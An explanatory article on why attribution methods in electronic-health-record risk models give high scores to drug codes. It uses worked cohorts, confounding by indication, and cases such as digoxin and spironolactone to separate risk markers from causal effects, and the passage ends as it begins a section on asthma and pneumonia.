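# Why medical prediction models highlight drug codes, and how to tell a cause from a marker

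## What does a high score on a drug code mean?

Clinical prediction models estimate the chance that a patient will develop an illness, suffer an event such as a heart attack, or die within a stated period. Older models use a few facts such as age, sex, smoking, blood pressure and cholesterol. Many newer ones use the electronic health record, which is the file of diagnoses, prescriptions, tests and procedures that clinics and hospitals keep on each patient, and they can take in several thousand kinds of entry. Nobody can trace by eye how so many entries combine into one number, so developers often add a post-hoc explanation. This is a separate method, run on the finished model, that gives each input an attribution score for its share in the prediction. Treatment codes, which record that someone prescribed, dispensed or billed for a drug or procedure, often score high.

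Cardiovascular models provide many examples. *Artificial intelligence predicts clinically relevant atrial high-rate episodes* compared three models that forecast bursts of fast atrial rhythm in people with implanted cardiac devices. Beta-blockers, which slow the heart and lower blood pressure, ranked first in two of the models and a close second to prior stroke in the third. In *Multimorbidity and major adverse cardiovascular events in antipsychotic users*, antiplatelet drugs, which make clots less likely, were among the seven strongest predictors. When the analysts switched the antiplatelet input to "yes" and held the other inputs constant, the predicted chance of a major cardiovascular event rose.

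Doctors give antiplatelets mainly to people whose arteries are already a concern, so a high place in such a ranking is not evidence that these drugs endanger the heart or that a patient would be safer without them. Published papers also use language that implies cause. *Predicting readmission rates in critically ill heart failure patients* describes painkillers, antibacterials and metabolic disorders as "protective factors", although a metabolic disorder presumably does not protect patients against readmission.

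### From a coded record to a risk

A coded record is a dated list. Du, Adamek and colleagues (2026), in *Explainable Transformer Models for Clinical Prediction Tasks on Structured Electronic Health Records*, print one for a hypothetical 40-year-old woman with asthma. It includes codes for prednisone tablets and an estradiol test, a low haematocrit, a depressive episode, and dozens more entries. Their system sorts each laboratory result into one of ten bands, from the lowest tenth of the population to the highest, so that tests can be listed in the same form as diagnoses. The model estimated a 0.60 probability that she would lose control of her asthma.

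The developer also has to choose an index date, the date on which the model makes its prediction, using only data recorded up to then. In *Refined selection of individuals for preventive cardiovascular disease treatment*, Rao, Li and colleagues (2024) chose a random date in each person's history and gave their model everything recorded up to that date: 3,858 distinct diagnoses, 390 categories of medication, 1,439 laboratory tests and 679 procedures. The choice of cohort also determines which drug codes the model can highlight. They excluded anyone who already had cardiovascular disease or a statin prescription, so no statin code can score high in their model.

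The model converts each code into a list of numbers, called an embedding, and adds information about timing, such as the patient's age at that entry. Layers of arithmetic then combine each entry with the others to produce a single risk. Training uses many thousands of patients to adjust the embeddings and the numbers in the layers until the predicted risks match what happened as closely as possible. It treats a code for a disease the same way as a code for its treatment, so if the two predict equally well, the model can rely on either.

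Some developers deliberately use dispensed drugs as stand-ins for missing diagnoses. Moshawih, Gharaibeh and colleagues (2026) did this in *Real-World Pharmacotherapy-Driven Cardiovascular Risk Prediction Using Interpretable Machine Learning*. They built their model on Jordan's national records, where doctors enter diagnoses inconsistently but the health ministry dispenses long-term drugs only for a documented condition. Lipid-lowering therapy was the most influential input. In one example patient, it contributed +0.49 to a model output of 0.943, compared with −0.04 for the average patient. The developers intended drugs to carry this information, so a clinician can read the high score roughly as a sign that the patient has a lipid disorder.

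### How the scoring methods work

The best-known scoring method, SHAP (SHapley Additive exPlanations), uses a rule that Lloyd Shapley published in 1953 for dividing a payout among players who earned it together. Ponce‐Bobadilla, Schmitt and colleagues (2024), in *Practical guide to SHAP analysis*, illustrate it with three drugs. Alone, drugs A, B and C produce response rates of 40, 50 and 60 percent. A with B gives 70, A with C gives 65, B with C gives 80, and all three give 90. The rule adds the drugs one at a time in every possible order and averages what each one adds on arrival. Drug A adds 40 points to nothing, 20 to B, 5 to C, and 10 to B and C together, for a weighted average of 20.83. B receives 33.33 and C 35.83, and the three shares make up the 90. In general,

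$$\phi_j=\sum_{S\subseteq N\setminus\{j\}}\frac{|S|!\,(|N|-|S|-1)!}{|N|!}\,\bigl[V(S\cup\{j\})-V(S)\bigr]$$

where N is the set of all players, S is any group that lacks player j, and V(S) is the payout that group earns. The fraction is the share of orderings in which exactly the members of S arrive before j.

SHAP keeps this arithmetic but treats the model's inputs as the players and its prediction for one patient as the payout. The scores then add up to the difference between that patient's prediction and the average prediction. To rank inputs across a population, analysts usually average the absolute size of the scores, which discards the sign, so a drug that mostly lowers predictions can top the chart. Because V in a risk model is a prediction, a drug code's share of it describes only how the model's output changes when the code enters the calculation. The shares in the three-drug illustration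 described what the drugs do to patients because V there was a response rate in people who took them.

Suppose a model predicts risk from two yes-or-no inputs, a diagnosis of coronary disease and a beta-blocker prescription. It starts at 4 percent and adds 8 percentage points for the diagnosis and 4 for the drug. Half the population has the diagnosis and half takes the drug, so the average prediction is 4 + 4 + 2 = 10 percent. A patient with both codes has a predicted risk of 16 percent, and the scores for the two codes must add up to the 6-point difference.

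- If only the diagnosis is known, the expected prediction is 4 + 8 + 2 = 14, because half of people take the drug.
- If only the drug is known, it is 4 + 4 + 4 = 12.
- The diagnosis adds 4 points when it comes first (10 to 14) and 4 when it comes second (12 to 16). Its Shapley value is 4.
- The drug adds 2 points in either position (10 to 12, or 14 to 16). Its Shapley value is 2.

Integrated gradients, a method common in models that read long records, starts from a baseline input and moves in a straight line to the patient's actual input, adding up how steeply the prediction responds to each component on the way:

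$$IG_i(x)=(x_i-x'_i)\int_0^1\frac{\partial F\bigl(x'+\alpha(x-x')\bigr)}{\partial x_i}\,d\alpha$$

Here x is the patient's input, x′ is the baseline, F is the model, and α runs from 0 at the baseline to 1 at the patient. In the two-input model the steepness is constant, so the diagnosis scores 8 and the drug scores 4 against an empty record. Both scores are double the Shapley values only because the baseline is now an empty record (4 percent) instead of the average patient (10 percent). Du and colleagues prefer integrated gradients because the amount of computation does not grow with the length of the record. Their baseline replaces every embedding with zeros, which does not correspond to any patient, including the same patient without the prescription.

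Perturbation methods change an input and measure how the output changes. The simplest one deletes a code. Deleting the beta-blocker lowers the output for the toy patient from 16 to 12, so the code scores 4. Rao, Li and colleagues (2021), in *An explainable Transformer-based deep learning model*, used a subtler method on a model of new heart failure in 100,071 British patients. They added random noise to each entry's embedding and used an algorithm to find how much noise could be added to each entry before the prediction shifted. Entries where only a little noise could be added scored high. For each drug or disease, they then divided the average score among patients who developed heart failure by the average among those who did not. A ratio above 1 links the entry to heart failure.

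### When a diagnosis and its drug compete for credit

Beta-blockers are more common in people with coronary disease than in people without it. The hand calculation did not account for this, because it filled in the missing input from the whole population. Suppose that of every 100 people, 40 have both codes, 40 have neither, 10 have only the diagnosis and 10 have only the drug. Half the people still have each code, but 80% of those with the diagnosis take the drug. If the drug code is the missing input for someone with the diagnosis, an analyst can fill it in independently, using the overall rate of 50%, or conditionally, using the 80% rate.

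With the conditional choice, the sum is 4 + 8 + 3.2 = 15.2 when only the diagnosis is known and 4 + 6.4 + 4 = 14.4 when only the drug is known. The diagnosis adds 5.2 points when it comes first and 1.6 when it comes second, so its score is the average, 3.4. The drug's score is 2.6. The difference is clearer in two other models, one that adds 12 points for the diagnosis and ignores the drug, and one that does the reverse.

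| Model | Absent input filled in | Diagnosis scores | Drug scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uses both codes | independently | 4.0 | 2.0 |
| Uses both codes | conditionally | 3.4 | 2.6 |
| Uses the diagnosis only | independently | 6.0 | 0.0 |
| Uses the diagnosis only | conditionally | 4.2 | 1.8 |
| Uses the drug only | independently | 0.0 | 6.0 |
| Uses the drug only | conditionally | 1.8 | 4.2 |

All these models predict 16 percent for people with both codes and 4 percent for people with neither, so they agree exactly on 80 of every 100 patients. But the beta-blocker's score ranges from 0 to 6 across them. A developer may end up with one model rather than another because of a random starting point or because a few clinics forgot to enter one of the codes.

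Both ways of filling in have drawbacks. Independent filling-in gives the model combinations that rarely occur, such as insulin without diabetes, and treats its predictions for them as reliable. Conditional filling-in gives the drug 1.8 points in a model that never uses it, because a prescription is evidence of the diagnosis. The independent version seems better for auditing software, since an input the model ignores scores zero, while the conditional version is closer to measuring what a code indicates about a patient. To interpret a ranking of correlated inputs, readers need to know which version produced it. *Deep learning for cardiovascular disease*, a review, lists an assumption of independent inputs among SHAP's limitations.

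Scoring codes by deleting them one at a time can fail when two codes are duplicates. If a model predicts 16 percent whenever either code is present, removing just one changes nothing, so both score zero even though together they account for the whole prediction.

Real models can also split importance between overlapping inputs. In *Web-based cardiovascular disease risk prediction using machine learning*, taking cholesterol-lowering medication raised the predicted risk, while diabetes, an established cause of cardiovascular disease, had only a modest influence. The paper's suggested reasons include overlap with glycated haemoglobin, a blood test that carries much of the same information, and good treatment of the participants' diabetes. The scores alone can't show which of these reasons apply.

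### Faithful, real or causal

A clinician who reads "beta-blocker: high" could take it to mean that the code affects the model's prediction, that people in the population with the code have more events, or that stopping the drug would lower the risk. A risk marker only has to be associated with the outcome, whereas changing a causal risk factor would change the chance of the outcome.

Attribution methods address faithfulness, which is whether a score reflects how the model made its prediction, and tests that scramble a model's weights check only that. *BiPETE* (2025), on a model of alcohol and substance use disorder, cautions that its scores reflect the model's internal reasoning and not absolute risk. CHAI's *Causality in Explainable AI* gives an example of the mistake in which a model flags sepsis, the explanation highlights low blood pressure, and the doctor concludes that sepsis lowered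 the pressure. The doctor may well be right, but the highlighting is not evidence of that cause.

Even a perfectly faithful explanation of a model doesn't show what a drug does to patients. PREDICT, a cardiovascular risk equation in clinical use in New Zealand, needs no post-hoc explanation because it is a regression whose coefficients can all be inspected. *Explanation Beyond Intuition* (Merry, Riddle and Warren, 2025) lists them as hazard ratios, which give the factor by which an input multiplies the rate of events. Blood-pressure drugs have a ratio of 1.40 for women and 1.34 for men, and antithrombotics 1.12 and 1.10. For a woman with average age, blood pressure and cholesterol and no other risk factor, ticking the blood-pressure drug box raises the predicted five-year risk from 1.68 to 2.35 percent. Unticking the box lowers the prediction again, but taking away her tablets would not lower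 her actual risk. The paper attributes the ratio to confounding by indication, meaning that patients receive the drugs because their risk is already high. It adds that a model can be fully explainable "but wrong" about the world.

In the heart failure model of Rao and colleagues, by contrast, drugs for hypertension had the lowest scores. The comparison is loose because the outcomes and scoring methods differ. But that model's inputs also included the diagnosis of hypertension, while PREDICT has only a blood-pressure reading, so the drug code adds different information in each model. The score therefore describes the code's role in one model, not a property of the drug.

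Simulations give the clearest evidence because the causes behind real records are never fully known. In *Explainable AI in Healthcare*, Carriero, de Hond and colleagues (2025) simulated 20,000 patients with specified causes of kidney disease and trained a standard tree-based model on them. The model discriminated well (an area under the curve of 0.80, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect), and its predicted risks were accurate. When they ranked the inputs using SHAP, insulin came first, although it had no effect on the kidneys in the simulation. It ranked highly because diabetes causes both kidney disease and insulin prescriptions, and the model had no input for diabetes. Smoking came last, although it is a cause, because it acts through hypertension, which was already an input. Older age lowered the predicted risk, although ageing raises the actual risk, because the data covered only people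 in hospital, and older people may be there for many other reasons.

All these associations existed in the simulated data, and it was correct to use them for prediction. A drug's score, whether high or low, therefore doesn't show whether the drug causes the outcome.

### Drawing the possible origins

Epidemiologists keep such cases apart with causal diagrams, in which an arrow runs from each cause to its effect. A high score on a drug code can come from any of these arrangements:

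```
Indication
  beta-blocker <-- angina --> heart attack

Reverse causation
  inhaler <-- unrecognised heart failure --> heart failure diagnosis

Drug effect
  anti-inflammatory painkiller --> heart failure

Recording practice
  drug code <-- frequent clinic visits --> outcome code
```

We can predict what a change in prescribing would do by erasing every arrow that points into the drug, because those factors no longer determine who gets it, and then checking whether an arrow still leads from the drug to the outcome. Only the painkiller still has such an arrow. In the other drawings, the drug and the outcome share a cause, so stopping the drug would not change the outcome. In every drawing, the drug code is associated with more events, so a training algorithm could give it the same weight.

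The heart failure study by Rao and colleagues contains a plausible example of each. They note that hypertension treatment can serve as a proxy for hypertension. Bronchodilators and cough preparations scored high, possibly because doctors had mistaken the breathlessness of early heart failure for a lung complaint. Anti-inflammatory painkillers may contribute to heart failure directly. Recording matters because the coding scheme put all analgesics in one group, even as the mix of drugs prescribed changed. The group scored high in the early 1990s, when most of its prescriptions were for non-opioids, and lower as doctors moved to opioids.

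A drug code can score high for several reasons at once. Glaucoma treatments scored high before 2000 and low afterwards. Rao and colleagues link this to timolol, a beta-blocker in eye drops that can slow the heart and was later replaced by newer drugs. Their explanation requires both a drug effect and a change in prescribing. It fits the change in scores over time, but they did not test it against the alternatives.

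### The Table 2 fallacy

The temptation to read a whole ranking causally predates machine learning. Medical papers usually report a regression in their second table, with one row per variable, and readers take each row as the effect of that variable with the others held fixed. In 2013 the epidemiologists Daniel Westreich and Sander Greenland named this the Table 2 fallacy. Readers can easily make the same mistake with a SHAP bar chart.

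The scores in a model can't all be read as causal effects, because each variable needs its own set of adjustments. To estimate the effect of insulin on the kidneys, an analyst must include diabetes, which drives both. To estimate the whole effect of smoking, the analyst must leave out hypertension, because adjusting for it removes the part of the harm that occurs through blood pressure. A model has only one list of inputs, so it can't meet these requirements for every variable. Carriero and colleagues say the assumptions behind a causal estimate typically hold for at most one variable, such as a treatment the analysis was designed to study. They stress that this applies as much to transparent models as to opaque ones.

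Merry and colleagues reject a causal reading of the 1.40 for blood-pressure drugs but accept one for a neighbouring coefficient. In PREDICT, each extra unit of blood pressure adds less risk in treated patients than in untreated ones, which they take to show that medication reduces the risk attached to each unit. It may do so, but blood pressure measured during treatment is also a poor guide to a patient's blood pressure in the years before treatment, and this alone could explain the smaller increase in risk per unit.

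## How can a harmless or helpful drug look dangerous?

Doctors give preventive drugs to people who seem likely to fall ill, and those people then fall ill more often than everyone else. A model trained on their records will link the drug to the illness even if the drug has no effect, or prevents some of the cases. Epidemiologists call this confounding by indication. *Assessment and Control for Confounding by Indication in Observational Studies* (Psaty, Koepsell and colleagues, 1999) defines it as a bias that can arise when a drug is a marker for a condition that leads doctors to prescribe it and also raises the risk of the outcome. The paper's example is calcium-channel blockers, which doctors prescribe for angina as well as for high blood pressure. Angina is a major risk factor for heart attack, so people on these drugs could have more heart attacks than other people with high blood pressure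 even if the drugs had no effect.

In confounding by severity, the patients being compared all have the same diagnosis, but the sicker ones are more likely to get the drug. *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* gives the example of insulin. Doctors often start it late in the course of diabetes, when the risk of a heart attack is already high, so insulin can appear to cause heart attacks. *Bias in pharmacoepidemiologic studies using secondary health care databases*, a review of 117 articles, treats severity as a form of confounding by indication, which 38 of the articles mentioned.

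Salas, Hofman and Stricker (1999) noted in *Confounding by indication* that researchers had also used the term for reverse causation and selection bias. The distinction matters because leaving out the most recent records can help with reverse causation, but not with confounding by a heart condition that a doctor diagnosed ten years ago.

Brookhart, Stürmer and colleagues (2010), in *Confounding control in healthcare database research*, trace this bias to good medical practice, since doctors try to treat the patients who stand to benefit most. It is usually worst when the outcome is what the drug is meant to prevent. Psaty and colleagues contrast this with unexpected side effects, such as the blood clots that early contraceptive pills caused. Doctors did not prescribe the pill based on patients' risk of clots, so confounding was less likely. Cardiovascular prediction models are prone to the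 bias because many of the drugs among their inputs are prescribed to prevent the events that the models predict.

### Ten thousand invented patients

Suppose a health service has 10,000 adult patients. Of these, 2,000 have coronary disease, and 20 percent of that group develop heart failure within the study period. Of the 8,000 without coronary disease, 5 percent develop it. Doctors prescribe beta-blockers to 70 percent of the coronary patients and, for other reasons, to 5 percent of everyone else. In this invented cohort, the drug has no effect on heart failure.

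| | Coronary disease | No coronary disease | Everyone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Take a beta-blocker | 1,400 | 400 | 1,800 |
| Of these, develop heart failure | 280 | 20 | 300 |
| Do not take one | 600 | 7,600 | 8,200 |
| Of these, develop heart failure | 120 | 380 | 500 |

Heart failure develops in 300 of the 1,800 users (16.7 percent) and 500 of the 8,200 non-users (6.1 percent). A model given only the drug code can do no better than predict these two rates. The average risk is 8 percent, so the drug code's Shapley value is +8.7 percentage points for a user and −1.9 for a non-user.

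The drug contributes nothing to the difference. Among coronary patients the risk is 20 percent with or without it (280 of 1,400, and 120 of 600), and among the rest it is 5 percent either way. The two groups differ in their mix of patients: 78 percent of users have coronary disease, against 7 percent of non-users. For a drug with no effect, the gap in risk between users and non-users is

$$\text{gap}=(r_1-r_0)\,(p_u-p_n)$$

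where r₁ and r₀ are the risks with and without the indication, and p_u and p_n are the shares of users and non-users who have it. Here that is (20 − 5) × (0.778 − 0.073), or 10.6 points.

More accurate prescribing therefore makes the drug look worse. If the doctors gave the same 1,800 prescriptions only to coronary patients, the risk among users would rise to 20 percent and the risk among non-users would fall to 5.4 percent, widening the gap to 14.6 points. The number of people who develop heart failure would still be 800.

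### Adding the diagnosis, and losing half of it

If the record contains every coronary diagnosis, a model that uses both the diagnosis and drug codes can predict a 20 percent risk for people with the diagnosis and 5 percent for people without it. The drug code then adds nothing to the prediction. With independent filling-in, SHAP gives a patient with both codes +12 points for the diagnosis and 0 for the drug. With conditional filling-in, the same patient gets +7.7 for the diagnosis and +4.3 for the drug.

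Real records are incomplete. Suppose the clinics fail to code half of the coronary diagnoses, at random. Among the 1,000 patients who have the code, the drug still makes no difference. Among the 9,000 without it, 14.5 percent of beta-blocker users develop heart failure, against 5.6 percent of non-users, because 700 of the 1,100 users have uncoded coronary disease, compared with 300 of the 7,900 non-users. Losing half of the diagnoses brings back most of the original gap among patients without the code. Even if the clinics miss only one diagnosis in ten, 8.9 percent of users without the code develop heart failure, against 5.1 percent of non-users.

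Now suppose the drug cuts each user's risk of heart failure by a quarter. The risk falls to 15 percent for coronary patients who take it and to 3.75 percent for other users, which prevents 75 cases. But a model with only the drug code still predicts a risk of 12.5 percent for users and 6.1 percent for non-users. Someone who mistook that gap for the drug's effect would expect about 115 fewer cases if all the users stopped taking it, when there would be 75 more. The drug would have to prevent 63 percent of cases among its users to bring their risk down to that of non-users.

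| Codes available to the model | Drug's true effect | People compared | Risk in users | Risk in non-users |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drug only | none | everyone | 16.7% | 6.1% |
| Drug and every diagnosis | none | diagnosis coded | 20% | 20% |
| Drug and every diagnosis | none | no diagnosis coded | 5% | 5% |
| Drug and half the diagnoses | none | no diagnosis coded | 14.5% | 5.6% |
| Drug only | cuts risk by a quarter | everyone | 12.5% | 6.1% |
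| Drug and half the diagnoses | cuts risk by a quarter | diagnosis coded | 15% | 20% |
| Drug and half the diagnoses | cuts risk by a quarter | no diagnosis coded | 10.9% | 5.6% |

The last two rows describe the same beta-blocker in the same model. Deleting the drug from a patient's record raises the predicted risk from 15 to 20 percent if the patient has a coded diagnosis, but lowers it from 10.9 to 5.6 percent for a patient without a coded diagnosis. A clinician who saw both explanations might think the drug protects the first patient and endangers the second, although it cuts the risk of both by the same proportion.

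### A woman with a blood pressure of 120

van Geloven, Keogh and colleagues (2025), in *The Risks of Risk Assessment*, found the same pattern in PREDICT, the New Zealand risk equation, whose developers used the primary care records of more than 400,000 people. They entered the details of a 75-year-old woman who smokes and takes blood-pressure medication. Her systolic pressure is 120 mmHg, and her total cholesterol is 3.5 times her HDL cholesterol. The equation gave her a 15 percent risk of cardiovascular disease within five years. When they switched the medication field from yes to no and left everything else alone, the risk fell to 11 percent.

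This is no reason for her to stop the tablets. The 15 percent comes from people who resemble her on the equation's inputs and take medication, while the 11 percent comes from people who resemble her and don't. Many in the first group probably had high blood pressure before treatment, and that history both led to the prescription and raised their cardiovascular risk. PREDICT has no input for an earlier diagnosis of hypertension, so the medication field stands in for it. The untreated women have a pressure of 120 without medication. If she stopped hers, she would still have her history, and her blood pressure would probably rise above 120.

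A developer might try to avoid this by fitting the equation only to people who take no blood-pressure drugs and using the result as her risk without treatment. According to van Geloven and colleagues, that would again give about 11 percent, because the untreated people are healthier to begin with. Neither approach gives her own risk if she stopped treatment, which is the number she and her doctor need.

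### Accuracy gives no warning

Both predictions in the invented cohort are accurate. A randomly chosen beta-blocker user does have a 16.7 percent chance of heart failure, so a developer who tested the drug-only model on new patients from the same health service would find nothing wrong.

Carriero and colleagues show the same thing with a more realistic algorithm in their kidney-disease simulation. They trained a model on 20,000 simulated patients with XGBoost, a widely used method that combines many small decision trees, using smoking, hypertension, age and insulin as inputs. When they tested it on 100,000 new patients from the same simulation, the area under the curve was 0.80 and the predicted risks matched the observed ones. Yet insulin, which had no effect on the kidneys, came first in the SHAP ranking. Diabetes led to both insulin use and kidney disease, but it was not one of the model's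 inputs. Carriero and colleagues expect that insulin would probably have lost its importance if diabetes had been included. They also point out that a patient who gave up insulin because of the ranking would be no safer from kidney disease and would probably become more ill.

The simulation's misleading results for smoking and age had other causes, and van Geloven and colleagues describe real cases similar to each. A model of deaths from COVID-19 in more than 17 million British adults gave smokers a lower risk than non-smokers. The model also included respiratory diseases, which smoking causes, so those inputs probably accounted for part of smoking's harm. Its developers warned against a causal reading, but policymakers at first took smoking to be protective, and France nearly left smokers out of its plans for shielding vulnerable people. Selection may explain why several models of patients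 with heart conditions have linked obesity to lower mortality. Obesity is a major cause of heart conditions, so patients who are not obese may have a different, more dangerous cause.

A score with an implausible sign may correctly describe the patients in the data, so Carriero and colleagues advise against treating it as evidence of a broken model, as developers sometimes do. They could explain every one of their results because they had specified the causes themselves and there were only a handful. Explaining results is much harder with hundreds of inputs and no agreed diagram of what causes what.

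### Would more diagnoses solve it?

Even a model with thousands of codes can make a harmless or helpful drug look dangerous. Recording every coronary diagnosis removed the bias completely in the invented cohort because every coronary patient had the same 20 percent risk. Suppose instead that half of the 2,000 coronary patients have mild disease, with a 10 percent risk, and half have severe disease, with a 30 percent risk. Doctors prescribe beta-blockers to 50 percent of the mild cases and 90 percent of the severe ones. The average risk is still 20 percent, 70 percent of the patients still take the drug, and the drug again does nothing. Although every diagnosis is recorded, 22.9 percent of users develop heart failure, compared with 13.3 percent of non-users. If the drug cuts risk by a quarter, the rate among users falls to 17.1 percent, which is still higher than the 13.3 percent among non-users.

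Psaty and colleagues found what looks like this pattern in real patients. They studied people treated for high blood pressure in a Seattle-area health plan, comparing those who had had a first heart attack with those of the same age and sex who had not. Among patients on a single drug, those taking beta-blockers had 1.26 times the risk of a heart attack of those taking diuretics. When Psaty and colleagues separated out patients with existing cardiovascular disease, mostly angina, the relative risk was 1.83 in that group and 1.00 in the rest.

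Psaty and colleagues think beta-blockers are probably a marker of a riskier condition in people with cardiovascular disease. Harm from the drugs is possible, but they consider it unlikely. If they are right, a yes-or-no entry for cardiovascular disease was too coarse, because among people who had the disease, those with angina, or with worse angina, were more likely to be on beta-blockers. The figure of 1.83 is based on only 63 heart attacks, so it is imprecise.

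Severity is often missing from coded data. *The reporting of studies conducted using observational routinely collected health data statement*, a set of reporting guidelines for drug studies, warns that billing data may contain little or nothing about why a doctor chose a drug, how severe the disease was or what the patient wanted. Electronic health records can be better, but the reason for a prescription may appear only in free-text notes, if at all. *Pharmacoepidemiology unpacked*, a 2026 guide for new researchers, adds that routine data are also incomplete on lifestyle, over-the-counter drugs and whether patients take their tablets.

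Unlike in the invented cohort, the gaps are also not random. Brookhart and colleagues note that a serious illness can keep a milder one off the list of codes for a hospital stay. Studies of discharge records have found that patients with codes for diabetes, angina or an old heart attack were less likely to die in hospital, apparently because hospitals under-record long-term conditions in patients who die. Adding such a diagnosis to a model doesn't restore the missing information about severity, and it may introduce a new distortion.

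Frailty can instead lower a drug's score. Doctors may not start a preventive drug in a patient who seems close to death, and very ill patients may stop taking theirs. Brookhart and colleagues suggest that this partly explains why elderly statin users have had much lower mortality than apparently similar non-users. A low score for a statin could therefore be as misleading as a high score for a beta-blocker.

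### A life-saving drug in well-matched records

Spironolactone, a heart failure drug, provides the best evidence that more recorded facts may not be enough. In the randomised trial RALES, it cut the death rate of patients with severe heart failure by 30 percent (hazard ratio 0.70, 95 percent confidence interval 0.60 to 0.82), and trials of a related drug showed an effect in the same direction. Freemantle, Marston and colleagues (2013), in *Making inferences on treatment effects from real world data*, tried to reproduce this result using British general practice records.

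They started with patients who had recently needed high doses of diuretics, a sign of congestion, and excluded people in palliative care or with certain other serious illnesses. They used many entries on demography, other illnesses and drug treatments to estimate each patient's probability of receiving spironolactone, called a propensity score. They then matched treated and untreated patients with nearly equal scores, 4,412 people in all. In the matched groups, spironolactone was associated with a substantial *increase* in deaths. This result differed from the trial's by 6.4 standard errors, far too much to be due to chance.

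The treated patients fared about as well as those in the trial, with just over 80 percent alive after a year. This suggests the problem was that the comparison group was too healthy. The results differed most from those of RALES among patients whose records made a spironolactone prescription seem unlikely. Freemantle and colleagues think the doctors who prescribed it to these patients knew something about the severity of their heart failure that was not in the data. The untreated patients matched to them had similar records but presumably milder disease.

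Adjustment can succeed when doctors prescribe on the basis of recorded facts. Freemantle and colleagues cite a study of statins in the same database, which used 39 patient characteristics to predict who would get the drug. Its results for heart attacks and similar events agreed closely with those of randomised trials. Doctors tend to prescribe statins according to a calculated long-term risk, based on things like age and cholesterol, whereas they prescribe spironolactone in response to how ill the patient looks. By this reasoning, a statin code in a model with good data on risk factors should carry less hidden information than a spironolactone code, although two studies can't establish a general rule.

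*Indication bias*, a machine-learning tutorial, uses records of about 34,000 intensive-care patients to test whether reaching intensive care sooner lowers the risk of sepsis. Sepsis was 2.24 percentage points more common among patients who arrived within three hours than among those who arrived later. Adjusting for age, sex, vital signs and blood tests reduced the gap only to 1.83 points. Nobody knows the true effect, but staff presumably rush the patients who look sickest, and the measurements used in the adjustment capture only part of what staff see.

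A model that uses thousands of codes has an advantage over one that uses a short list of diagnoses, because some codes are indirect evidence of what nobody wrote down. For example, Brookhart and colleagues note that an order for oxygen canisters may indicate failing health, and frequent cholesterol tests may indicate that someone is worried about a patient's heart. In several studies where researchers roughly knew a drug's true effect, an algorithm that selected many such codes did as well as or better than other approaches.

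But extra inputs can also make a drug look more dangerous. Suppose one clinic prescribes beta-blockers freely and another sparingly, for reasons unrelated to their patients' hearts. If a model includes the clinic, the remaining differences in who gets the drug depend more heavily on unrecorded illness, and the drug's association with heart failure can grow. Brookhart and colleagues warn that the usual statistical methods for choosing inputs may select such variables, and that no statistical test can identify which variables are confounders. Researchers have to identify confounders from knowledge of the disease and of how doctors treat it.

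### Digoxin

Digoxin has long looked dangerous partly because the patients who take it tend to be sicker. The drug strengthens the heartbeat and slows the heart in atrial fibrillation, an irregular heart rhythm. *Safety and efficacy of digoxin* (Ziff, Lane and colleagues, 2015) reviewed 52 studies with 621,845 patients. People on digoxin were 2.4 years older than the comparison patients and more likely to have diabetes and take diuretics. Their hearts were also weaker, pumping out 33 percent of the blood in the main chamber with each beat, compared with 42 percent.

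| Type of analysis | Patients | Risk of death relative to no digoxin |
|---|---|---|
| Observational, no adjustment | 331,935 | 1.76 |
| Observational, adjusted for recorded differences | 245,049 | 1.61 |
| Observational, matched on propensity score | 414,604 | 1.18 |
| Randomised trials | 8,406 | 0.99 |

The decline down the table suggests that better adjustment removes some of the apparent danger, but the rows do not all cover the same patients. All seven trials enrolled people with heart failure, while the observational studies also covered other populations. A fairer comparison with the trials is the unadjusted risk ratio from studies limited to heart failure or atrial fibrillation, which was 1.33 rather than 1.76. Even that figure suggests a danger that randomised patients did not experience. In the largest trial, digoxin reduced hospital admissions for heart failure by 28 percent, so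 a drug with some benefit looked lethal in observational data. In *Trials are best, ignore the rest*, an editorial on the review, Cole observes that many clinicians keep digoxin as a last resort for severe or worsening heart failure. The people who take it are therefore already more likely to die.

Researchers disagree about whether confounding explains the whole association. *Effect of digoxin on all-cause and cardiovascular mortality*, which pooled 12 meta-analyses, reports a 19 percent higher death rate with digoxin and rates the evidence as moderately certain. Pooling makes the estimate more precise, but it can't remove a bias that the underlying studies share. *Reconsidering Digoxin in Atrial Fibrillation* (2025) attributes the excess deaths to confounding. It cites a trial in which low-dose digoxin controlled patients' resting heart rate about as well as a beta-blocker did, with fewer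 adverse effects. That trial did not compare digoxin with a placebo and lasted only a year, so it can't establish whether digoxin raises the death rate. Given the heart failure results, confounding seems the more likely explanation in atrial fibrillation too, but the evidence is weaker than it is for heart failure.

In a more recent trial, DIGIT-HF, the related drug digitoxin reduced a combined measure of deaths and first admissions for worsening heart failure by 18 percent. The American College of Cardiology's *Adding Another Digit to Guideline-Directed Medical Therapy For Heart Failure?* (2025) cautions that the two drugs differ pharmacologically and that the result may not apply to digoxin.

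### How much can a hidden factor explain?

An unrecorded confounder is always possible, but it can explain a drug's whole excess risk only if it is strongly enough linked to both the drug and the outcome. Psaty and colleagues calculated how strong those links would have to be for one of their own results. After adjustment for known risk factors, users of calcium-channel blockers had 1.57 times the heart attack risk of beta-blocker users. If 20 percent of patients had a hidden condition, it would need to multiply the odds of a heart attack by five and the odds of receiving a calcium-channel blocker by four to account for the whole excess. Existing cardiovascular disease, an obvious confounder that they had already measured, multiplied those odds by only about 2.3 and 2.0. They concluded that a hidden factor that strong was implausible.

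That argument is much weaker for a drug code in a risk model. Psaty and colleagues compared two drugs that doctors prescribe for the same conditions, so the indication could not differ much between the groups. A risk model usually compares people who take a drug with everyone who doesn't, most of whom never had a reason to take it. In the invented cohort, coronary disease multiplies the odds of heart failure by 4.75 and the odds of a beta-blocker prescription by 44.

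## When does a score reflect what the treatment does?

Treatments change what happens to patients, so the records also reflect their real effects. But in a model, a drug's effect may show up in the score for the disease instead of the drug, or be spread across everyone's predicted risk. The best-known example is treatment masking, in which a dangerous condition looks safe in the data because doctors effectively treated the patients who had it.

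### Asthma and pneumonia

In the 1990s, a research project centred on Pittsburgh tried to identify pneumonia patients who could safely stay at home, which would save money and be more comfortable for people with mild cases. *An evaluation of machine-learning methods for predicting pneumonia mortality* (Cooper, Aliferis and colleagues, 1997) tested eight methods on the records of 14,199 adults from 78 American hospitals. Clinicians chose 46 facts about each patient, including age, asthma, breathing rate and X-ray findings. The researchers trained the models on 9,847 patients, then used them to predict which of the other 4,352 would die in hospital. About 11 percent of all patients died.

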